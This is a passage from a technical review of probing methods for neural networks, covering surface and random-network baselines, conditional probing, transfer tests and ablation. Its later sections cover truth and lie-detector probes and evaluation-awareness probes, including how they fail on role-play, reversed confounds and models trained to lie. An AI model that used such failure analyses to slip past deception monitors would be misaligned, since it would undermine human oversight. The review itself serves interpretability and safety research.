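A control task cannot show how much a confound such as word order helps a probe. Another approach is to train a second classifier on the real labels, using only the input or the activations of an untrained network. Its accuracy shows how much of the probe's accuracy was possible without the network's training.

### Classifiers that see only the surface

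For part-of-speech tagging, the simplest baseline built from the input is a table that gives each word its most common tag. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that such a table correctly tagged 89.9% of the words in a set of news articles. A probe with 90% accuracy on the same articles would therefore reveal almost nothing about the network.

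*Excess Separability* uses a richer baseline to test whether a language model has trained on a benchmark's questions. A probe tries to tell from the model's activations whether a question belongs to the benchmark or to a reference set that the model has not seen. The surface classifier tries to do the same from four kinds of information:

- the average of the vectors with which the model first represents the question's tokens
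- the frequencies of short character sequences
- simple measures such as length and the share of digits
- the probabilities that a different language model gives to the text.

Excess separability is the probe's accuracy minus the surface classifier's. The paper also reruns the analysis with a random label for each question, to check for leaks between the training and test data.

The surface classifier alone was about 86% accurate on WikiMIA, a test set in which the seen and unseen texts come from different periods. A probe that separates these texts may therefore be detecting differences in topic and style. On texts from the training and held-out parts of one corpus, the Pile, the surface classifier scored between 49% and 52%, close to chance.

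Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's was unreliable. In simulations where the model had memorised nothing, the paper increased the number of surface features from 96 to 1,200, and the rate of false alarms rose from 3% to 99%. With a limited number of questions, a classifier with many features estimates its weights poorly, so the baseline's accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the probe's lead looked larger.

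The paper's solution is to test how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. If *A_l* is the accuracy at layer *l* and the weights *w_l* add up to zero, then

Σ *w_l* (*A_l* − *A*_surface) = Σ *w_l* *A_l*,

so the surface classifier's accuracy cancels out. Surface differences can themselves be easier to decode in some layers than in others. To correct for this, the paper splits the reference questions into two groups that differ on the surface, measures how well a probe separates them at each layer, and subtracts the result.

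With these corrections, the test found no contamination in the Pile comparisons. A harder test used models that their developers had deliberately trained on a random subset of a benchmark. One of four comparisons gave a *p*-value of 0.0075, but it involved questions the model had seen 7 times, and questions seen 50 times gave no significant result. The correction for surface differences was also an estimate, and it varied more than the test statistic did under random relabelling. Accounting for this variation raised the *p*-value to 0.0745.

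No finding of contamination survived, although these models had trained on the questions. Either their activations contain no linear trace of that training, or the test is not sensitive enough to detect one.

### Places and dates in word vectors

Surface baselines can also challenge well-known results about what language models represent. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes on Llama 2 could predict where a place is and when a historical figure died. They took this as evidence that the model had learned more than superficial statistics.

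*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words that tend to occur near it. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name. A second baseline used one vector for each Wikipedia article, so places or people that share a name had separate vectors.

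The table gives results for held-out names that have an article vector. *R*² is the share of variance the probe predicts. It is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for one that predicts perfectly.

| Representation | Latitude / longitude (*R*²) | Median error (km) | Year of death (*R*²) | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
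| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors' *R*² matches Pythia's on places and nearly matches Llama 2's on dates. But their median error on places is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama 2's. *R*² gives heavy weight to the largest errors, so Pythia must have some very large ones that offset its smaller typical error.

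*R*² is also a poor test of whether a model has a detailed map. Predicting that each place is at the average position of its true country gives an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, even Llama 2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude). When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of training, every representation did worse on that continent than guessing the average.

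*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why linear probes can read coordinates so well from word vectors. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are. The paper proves that this pattern produces map-like arrangements in word embeddings, which allow a linear probe to read the coordinates. It also finds similar arrangements in large language models.

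Whether such word associations are a confound is debatable. The brightness of a photograph has nothing to do with which animal it shows, but a system that learns only from text may have to learn geography through word associations. On that view, the word vectors also encode location, though roughly. Barenholtz claims only that decoding accuracy cannot distinguish an internal model of the world from a record of associations, not that language models lack internal models. The article vectors also have an advantage, because the right place or person is already identified for them and they are trained on Wikipedia, the source of the names.

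A better test would use places whose associations are misleading. For example, a probe that relied on the usual associations of the word "London" would put London, Ontario, in England.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one, but its weights are still random. Researchers run the same text through it and train a probe on its activations. Zhang and Bowman were among the first to use this baseline for grammatical tasks. (They credit Conneau and colleagues with using it earlier to study sentence vectors.)

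They used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and updates an internal state at each step. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It predicted either parts of speech or supertags, a set of 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy after training on all the labelled sentences and after training on 1% of them.

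| Source of the prediction | Part of speech, all data | Part of speech, 1% | Supertags, all data | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common tag for each word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained network, first layer | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Best trained network | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the data, its part-of-speech accuracy on the untrained network was within 3.3 points of its accuracy on the best trained network. Even with random weights, each state depends on the current word and its neighbours, so a probe with enough examples can learn which tags go with which combinations of words. With 1% of the data, the training set contained too few combinations, and the probe did worse than the simple table.

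Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify neighbouring words. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained network, so the trained networks' advantage in tagging cannot come from a better record of those words.

The baseline also affects comparisons between layers. In the untrained network, parts of speech were easier to decode from the first layer (93.7%) than from the second (90.5%), so the architecture alone can produce a difference like the one researchers had reported for ELMo. However, the two layers performed about equally well in the trained bidirectional language models, the closest to ELMo in this study.

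An untrained network has learned nothing about grammar, so when a probe on it scores highly, the information must come from the input and the probe's training labels. The trained network may still encode the feature, because its probe may reach the same accuracy by using a grammatical category instead of memorised combinations of words. In the example where word order predicted grammatical role 95% of the time, a probe on a random network that preserved word order would outscore a probe on the trained network that encoded the role. Likewise, the simulated voxels with no orientation preference did not show that real V1 lacks neurons tuned to orientation.

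### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have recently applied the same check to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope each direction corresponds to a recognisable concept. To test this, they have a language model describe the texts that activate a direction, then measure how well the description predicts which other words activate it.

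Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, automated descriptions of the autoencoders' features were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models. Scores fell to around chance only when the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Apparently, giving each token the same vector every time was enough to produce good scores.

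Another measure did separate the trained models from the random copies. In the random copies, a direction tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The similar scores on the usual measure show a weakness in that measure. Heap and colleagues say their results do not show that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models.

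A baseline can also randomize the autoencoder instead of the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained but fixed or restricted parts of the autoencoder at random values. These versions scored 0.87 for the accuracy of descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. When probes used individual directions, the scores were 0.69 for these versions and 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders.

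In one version, directions could turn by up to 37° from their random starting points. A direction that started out unrelated to a concept could therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, so some of this version's success may reflect real learning.

### What the representation adds to a baseline

Comparing a probe's accuracy with a baseline's can hide what a network contributes. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only for words used in an unusual way, such as "walk" as a noun. This layer has the information missing from a table of each word's most common tag, but a probe on it would be less accurate than the table, because most words have their usual tag.

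*Conditional probing* avoids this problem by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline *B* with zeros in place of the activations, and the other receives *B* together with the activations *R*. The difference in their losses estimates the usable information that *R* adds about the label *Y*:

*I_𝒱(R→Y | B) = H_𝒱(Y|B) − H_𝒱(Y|B, R)*.

Both terms use the same fixed family *𝒱* of classifiers. The gain is never negative in theory, because a classifier can always give the activations zero weight.

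If the activations carry only the confound, and the baseline already contains it, the gain is zero. Take a family of linear classifiers and let *R* be a linear function of the baseline, *R = MB + c*. A classifier that sees both computes a score for each label,

*u·B + v·R + k = (u + Mᵀv)·B + (v·c + k)*.

The right-hand side is a linear classifier that sees only *B*. It can match anything the first classifier achieves, so *R* adds nothing. Noise in *R* that is unrelated to the label and the baseline doesn't help either, because random changes to the scores cannot lower the average loss.

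In the grammatical role example, word order alone leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the role. Adding the network that encodes only word order leaves this unchanged, so the gain is zero. If the other network encodes the role correctly 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to word order, adding it lowers the uncertainty to 0.171 bits, a gain of 0.115 bits.

Comparing accuracies would not have shown this difference. When word order and the second network disagree, word order is still right 68% of the time, so the best classifier always follows word order and its accuracy stays at 95%. But the classifier can be more confident when the two agree and less confident when they disagree, which lowers its loss.

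The baseline must contain the confound in a form that the classifiers can use. Suppose the label depends on whether a word is near the middle of a sentence, and the baseline gives the word's position as a single number. A linear classifier can separate early positions from late ones but cannot pick out the middle. If the network has a unit that responds to middle positions, the gain will be positive even though the network encodes only position. Giving each position its own entry in the baseline solves this. A confound with only two values, such as before or after the verb, does not cause the problem, because a linear function can match any function of a two-valued variable.

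*Conditional probing* again compared how well ELMo's layers represent parts of speech, using the word vectors from before ELMo adds context as the baseline. For the detailed English tags, the first layer's lead over the second was 0.04 bits when the baseline's result was subtracted, and 0.01 bits with conditional probing. Most of that lead therefore came from information already in the word vectors, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. The first layer still led, however, whereas selectivity had put the second layer ahead. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer model, the part-of-speech information that the word vectors lacked also persisted into deeper layers than subtraction suggested.

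These differences are small enough for estimation error to matter. In theory, conditional probing never gives a smaller gain than subtraction, because the probe can ignore the baseline. Yet for sentiment in ELMo's first layer, conditional probing gave a gain of 0.17 bits, compared with 0.18 for subtraction.

Barenholtz's experiments allow a similar comparison for places. On the larger set of names covered by GloVe, the word vectors alone gave an *R*² of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Combining them with Llama 2's activations raised both to 0.88, gains of 0.41 and 0.35. Llama 2's activations alone also gave 0.88 for both, so the word vectors added essentially nothing to them.

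The article vectors are a harder baseline, but Llama 2's *R*² was about 0.1 higher than theirs. Its gain over them must be at least that large, apart from estimation error. Llama 2 therefore contains usable information about location that neither baseline has, though that information could still consist of richer word associations.

### Fitting many features at once

Researchers often suspect many confounds that correlate with each other. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, fit them all at once. Their method, ICON, takes a list of features and the outcome that the network was trained to predict, and estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. It is therefore an encoding model, like Roth and colleagues' models with and without orientation weights.

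ICON first finds the weighted sum of features and the weighted sum of units that vary together most strongly. It subtracts both from the data and repeats the search until a new pair would add little. Within each pair, it ranks the features by weight and credits each only with variation that higher-ranked features have not explained. Any variation remaining at the end counts as unexplained.

The researchers tested ICON on a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. They added an artificial microscope border to some test images. The network's training images had no such border, so it could not have learned to rely on one. As the researchers strengthened the correlation between the border and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94, ICON's estimate of the border's importance in the last two layers stayed below 1%, while the linear probe's estimate rose to as much as 12%. For networks trained on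 images with the border, ICON's estimate increased with their reliance on it, up to 43%.

In another test, a network used brain scans to identify binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy. A probe suggested that the network relied on sex and several health-related features, while ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This drop supports ICON's result because the retraining test did not depend on ICON.

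ICON still makes considerable errors. In simulations with known answers, it assigned 34% and 22% of the importance to the wrong features in the two layers before the output. The best of seven other methods misassigned 52% and 39%.

By convention, it also assigns variation shared between features to the feature with the largest weight. If a network relies on two correlated features, the method will understate its reliance on the weaker one. It could understate reliance on a shortcut in the same way, by assigning variation that the shortcut shares with the outcome to the outcome. The tests on networks that had learned to use the microscope border did not fully address this risk, because the border appeared in only 10% of the melanoma images used for the audit.

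### Confounds missing from the baseline

ICON cannot identify a feature that is not on its list. For a network that predicts age from brain scans, age and 30 other features left about 22% of the variation in the output unexplained. A large unexplained share can mean that a feature is missing from the list, but it can also come from features that the network encodes nonlinearly. If a missing confound correlates with a listed feature, ICON may attribute the confound's effect to that feature, leaving no unexplained variation to reveal the omission.

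Conditional probing likewise counts the contribution of any confound missing from the baseline as a gain from the representation. *Excess Separability* acknowledges that a probe may beat all the surface features a researcher has listed and still rely on another one. An untrained network does not require a list, but it controls only for confounds that remain easy to decode under random weights. Training may make a confound easier to decode. In Klein's restaurant reviews, for example, a trained model probably represents the customer's opinion of the food more clearly than a random one, so a probe for the opinion of the service could beat the untrained baseline by using the opinion of the food.

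Researchers can identify a confound, try to remove it, and still leave some of it in the data. In a study of how a language model represents emotions, the stories used to find the representation of each emotion were not allowed to include its name. Barenholtz tested averaged word vectors on stories that another model had written under the same rule. Using these averages, he identified the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with about 8% for guessing. The stories still contained other words that usually accompany the emotion.

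Similarly, blurring the edges of the ring did not remove vignetting from the experiments with stripes. Adding the effect of vignetting to the baseline would not have helped either, because with a fixed ring, a baseline that fully captured the effect would already identify the orientation. The gain over that baseline would be zero even if the visual cortex were full of neurons tuned to orientation.

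## Probes tested on planted and shifted confounds

Researchers can plant a confound in the data, as Klein did with the restaurant reviews, rather than look for one that is already there. They then know how a good probe should behave when the confound changes. Other researchers have removed a property from a network's training task, replaced the backgrounds of photographs, or tested probes on data in which a confound contradicts the label.

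### Properties that the training task does not need

An early experiment of this kind tested whether a network used a feature, rather than whether a probe relied on a confound. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They then probed the networks' sentence vectors for the tense of the main verb and for whether its subject and object were singular or plural. For each property, they also trained networks on sentences in which it never varied. For tense, every main verb was in the past, so tense could not help with the task.

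This made little difference to the probes' accuracy. Chance was 50%. Across four network designs, the probes identified tense with 80% to 83% accuracy after ordinary training and 78% to 83% after training on past-tense sentences only. The corresponding ranges were 77% to 82% and 76% to 80% for the subject, and 73% to 76% and 72% to 75% for the object. Memorised words cannot explain these scores, because the words that carried the labels in the probes' training set did not appear in their test set.

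Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which another system had learned from a large collection of text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to 61–64%, again whether or not tense had varied in training.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network compared the first letters of two strings made of *a* and *b*. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the *c* well above chance, although it was useless for the task, and networks with fewer units retained less information about it. They concluded that networks can encode properties incidentally, so a probe cannot show what information a network relies on.

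They also warned that a successful probe shows only that a network encodes something correlated with the label. To test this, researchers need to control a second property that could explain the probe's success. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) varied the correlation between pairs of known concepts and found that probes recovered the concepts consistently up to a correlation of 0.5, but less well beyond it. If two yes-or-no properties are each present in half the examples, a correlation of 0.5 means that they agree in 75% of examples. The 90% agreement in Klein's reviews would be a correlation of 0.8.

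### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, investigated how accurate a probe can be without any example of the concept it is supposed to detect. They used ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and probed a late layer for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For horses, the procedure was as follows:

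1. Train a standard linear probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train another probe to separate these 50 mistakes, now labelled "horse", from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which contain a horse.

Across the 148 concepts, the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained on mistakes averaged 74%. The two kinds of probe also had similar weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. For comparison, the similarity between the probes for sinks and toilets was 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues concluded that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, such as the one between horses and the grass that often surrounds them.

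The 74% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose the layer had a direction that encoded only horses, and that images without horses varied along it at random. The standard probe's false positives would then be the horseless images that happened to score high on this direction. A probe trained to pick out those images would find the same direction and detect horses about as accurately as the standard probe, even with no confound involved. Some of the false positives may also be images of cows or zebras, which resemble horses in shape as well as surroundings.

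The paper's proposed measures of alignment test the role of the background more directly:

- Hard accuracy is a probe's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds the researchers have replaced with random ones.
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for a concept that comes from the part of the image the object covers.
- Augmentation robustness is high if the probe's score changes little, relative to the overall change in activations, when the researchers flip an image, remove its colour, add noise or replace its background.

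The study compared standard probes with probes trained to match the object's outline. It also tested versions of each that had to give a visual feature the same weight wherever it appeared in the image.

| Probe | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Standard, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
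| Outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Outline, same weights everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |
| Average of the two "same weights" probes | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 |

The standard probe's accuracy fell most of the way to chance when the background stopped being informative. This is much better evidence of a confound than the results from the probes trained on mistakes, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. An object pasted onto a random background makes an unusual image, which may disturb the network's activations in other ways. Even the outline probes, which depended less on the background, reached only about 60%. Training a probe on images with random backgrounds would show how much information about the object remains in the activations.

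The other two measures are less informative on their own. If the evidence for a concept came equally from all parts of an image, the segmentation score would equal the share of the image that the object covers, so a score of 0.161 is hard to interpret without knowing that share. The robustness scores were all above 0.9, but a random direction would probably score close to 1 too, because in a space with so many dimensions it is nearly at right angles to almost any change.

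None of the probes was fully aligned with its concept. The researchers also mapped which parts of an image raised a probe's score and found that probes for buildings often responded to the upper corners. They suspect these probes used the sky to detect outdoor scenes.

More training images helped standard probes but not probes that subtract the average activation for images without the concept from the average for images with it. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one on a beach hardly changes the average, but it can shift the boundary of a classifier trained to get every example right.

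### How to read a transfer test

In a transfer test, researchers train a probe in one condition and test it in another where the confound has changed. A simple model shows what to expect. Let *T* be +1 for one label and −1 for the other, and let *C* be the same for the confound. Suppose the probe's score is

*s = αT + βC + noise*,

where *α* and *β* are the weights it gives to the feature and the confound. During training, *C* usually equals *T*, so both terms help.

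If *C* is unrelated to *T* in the test set, a probe that relies only on the confound performs at chance. If the confound is reversed in the test set, so that *C* = −*T*, the score becomes (*α* − *β*)*T* + noise. The probe then performs above chance if it relies more on the feature, at chance if it relies equally on both, and below chance if it relies more on the confound.

Success therefore shows that the probe does not depend mainly on the confound that changed, though it could still depend on another that the researchers left in place. As with the decoders trained on ring patterns and tested on wedges, a fall to chance is ambiguous, but a fall below chance shows that the probe is using real information with the labels reversed. This usually happens because the confound has reversed, but the network's encoding of the feature might have reversed instead.

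### Negated statements

Probes for truthfulness have gone through many such tests. Researchers give a language model true and false statements and train a probe to distinguish them using the model's activations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt several of these probes for LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model. They used probes with several hidden layers and trained them on statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions.

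The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic left out of training. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%. For statements about companies, it fell from 72–77% to 43–56%. They then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, but accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to 53–60%.

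They list many properties that could coincide with truth in the training data, including "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". The first cannot by itself explain the results for scientific facts. A probe that detected it would call every negated statement false, and would score about 50% because about half of those statements are false. To score below 50%, the probe must respond partly to whether the earth and the sun are related in the way the sentence describes, ignoring the word "not". If negation exactly reverses this confound, and the noise is normally distributed and equally large in both tests, accuracies of 82% and 37% imply that the probe gave the confound about twice the weight it gave truth.

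Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that how well a truth probe transfers from affirmative to negated statements depends on the layer. They trained linear probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every false statement above every true one gives 0.

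From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, so they got nearly all of them backwards. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds of statement. Testing only affirmative statements would have shown no important difference between these layers.

The change between layers also helps explain an earlier finding. *Truth is Universal* (2024) described two directions related to truth, one that reverses with negation and one that stays stable, and used them to build a classifier with 94% accuracy on simple statements. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth each direction explained. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12, which the earlier paper had analysed, each explained about 33%, and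 in the middle layers the stable direction explained more than the reversing one. They therefore think the earlier paper analysed a layer where the model was only partway through its processing.

Other tests suggest that probes for later models can handle negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that the model matters more than the type of probe. It tested whether probes transfer from affirmative to negated statements on six matched topics, using Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found strong transfer across simple logical changes and weaker transfer to general question answering. Its criterion for success was weak, since it required only an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

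*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a classifier that used only the wording of the statements. Both were trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities, then tested on negated statements about Spanish translations. The wording classifier scored 0.50, while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two Llama 2 models, so wording alone cannot explain the probes' success.

### Prompts, formats and roles

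Probes can also depend on the format of a whole prompt. Some researchers have used probes to argue that models can tell when someone is testing them. The test prompts in these studies usually look like exam questions, while the ordinary prompts look like chat. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated purpose from format by building prompts with all four combinations of the two. The table shows how many prompts of each type the probes classified as tests.

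| Training data | Test, exam format | Test, chat format | Ordinary use, chat format | Ordinary use, exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two usual combinations | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four combinations | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe almost always classified prompts by their format. The probe trained on all four combinations did much better, and Devbunova concludes that it had learned the underlying concept. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker, because the chat-format tests all came from one dialogue collection and the ordinary chats from another, so the probe may have learned to recognise the collections. It also failed to classify any prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as a test.

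von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier truth and deception probes, plus a version of one that they adapted for chat. They instructed models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and asked each character about 100 questions. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its normal role as an assistant.

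In the simplest test, every true answer came after the normal instructions and every false one came after instructions to play a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character's instructions. In further tests, they reversed particular confounds. To reverse compliance, for example, they might ask for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compare the correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones.

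The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. It lists four of the earlier probes, labeled by their training data, and then a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed.

| Training data | Different instructions | Same instructions | Likelihood reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts and negations, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
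| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only one earlier probe scored above chance when compliance was reversed. It reached 0.956, but it had scored 0.196 in the simplest test, where it ranked answers backwards, so this was hardly a success. The other earlier probes all seem to have relied on compliance more than on truth. The one trained on true and false answers to the same prompt still performed well when both answers followed the same instructions.

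The new probe's training data included questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, so truth no longer correlated with compliance or likelihood. As von Klinski and colleagues point out, its perfect scores on the reversed confounds are therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with the characters is more impressive, because it trained only on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols. It also scored at least 0.900 in both tests with characters on two Gemma models.

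A probe that passes tests for known confounds can still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all the reversed confounds, but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's instructions. Something the researchers had not identified must have caused the failure. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a similar problem with a different kind of lie. Probes detected lies in models instructed to lie, and did better on more capable models. But their performance dropped sharply on 13 models that researchers had trained to lie and whose hidden beliefs they had verified.

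### Whether failed transfer shows absence

The main objection to transfer tests is that a probe may fail in a new context because the network encodes the same feature differently there. In a possible example from Poulis and colleagues, a probe trained on statements that count two cities scored only 0.57 on statements that count five, but a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about which of the five-city statements were true, and the transferred probe missed most of it.

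Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make the objection central to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others. But the probes mostly failed, scoring about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the data sets performed well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions, which training on one kind of truth can fail to find.

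The combined probe does not prove that the model has one shared representation of truth. Suppose one unit signals truth in factual statements and is inactive otherwise, and another does the same when the user has stated an opinion. A probe that adds the two units works in both situations, although the network represents truth separately in each. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of this kind. A stricter test would train the probe on all but one kind of data and test it on the kind left out.

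Probes that succeed separately in each context can also be misleading. An early layer might have one unit that is +1 when a city and a country belong together and −1 otherwise, and another that is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Truth would then be the product of the two. A probe trained only on affirmative statements would be perfect, and so would one trained only on negated statements, with the opposite weights. The layer would seem to encode truth differently in each context, but neither unit varies with truth when all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe trained on this balanced mixture could not separate true from false statements, so mixed training can expose this case.

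Comparing the weights of different probes is an unreliable alternative. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of truth probes from different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and took this as evidence against a universal representation of truth. But two probes can have orthogonal weights and still make identical predictions, for example if each reads a different one of two units whose activations are always equal. Ying and colleagues corrected for this by giving more importance to directions along which the activations vary more. The corrected similarity explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

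One of their results also shows why a score below chance needs careful interpretation. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted true statements as lies because the prompt called for false ones. A probe trained with these labels scored 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, possibly because it had partly learned to detect truth with the labels reversed.

A model's encoding may change within a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples, the probe's classifications reversed. They suspected that the probe had learned which answer the situation called for, so they added opposite-day examples to its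 training data.

They then replayed conversations in which a model discussed its own consciousness or claimed spiritual powers. The improved probe still worked on general science questions, but its classifications reversed on questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). A general failure of the probe cannot explain this, because only some topics were affected. The model may have changed what it represented as true, or the probe may still have followed the answer that suited the model's role.

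Von Klinski and colleagues also included instructions to answer wrongly in their new probe's training data, and the probe still identified true answers when the model played a character. But they tested it only on single questions, not on characters that develop over a long conversation. The two results may therefore differ because of the length of the exchange, the models or the probes. Running both probes on the same conversations would help show which.

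## Interventions on the decoded feature

A probe can pass every transfer test and still find something the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the network's output changes.

If *w* is the vector of the probe's weights and *x* is the network's activity, one option is to remove the direction:

*x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w*.

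Removing the activation's component along the probe's weight vector *w* sets the probe's weighted sum to zero and leaves everything at right angles to *w* unchanged. Steering instead adds a multiple of *w* to the activation, *x′ = x + αw*. Any large edit can disturb a network, so researchers compare the effect with that of equally large edits along random directions.

### Removing grammar from BERT

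Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used removal to find out which grammatical properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually find the property in another. They therefore worked in steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the last layer's activations.
2. Remove the probe's directions, one for each label.
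3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until its accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the edited activations.

The control removed the same number of random directions. The table gives results for text that included the word BERT had to predict. BERT's accuracy before any edit was 94%.

| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
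|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency type | 738 | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information damaged BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did. For dependency type the comparison is almost useless, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the predictions. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not harm the predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in an earlier layer and not need it afterward.

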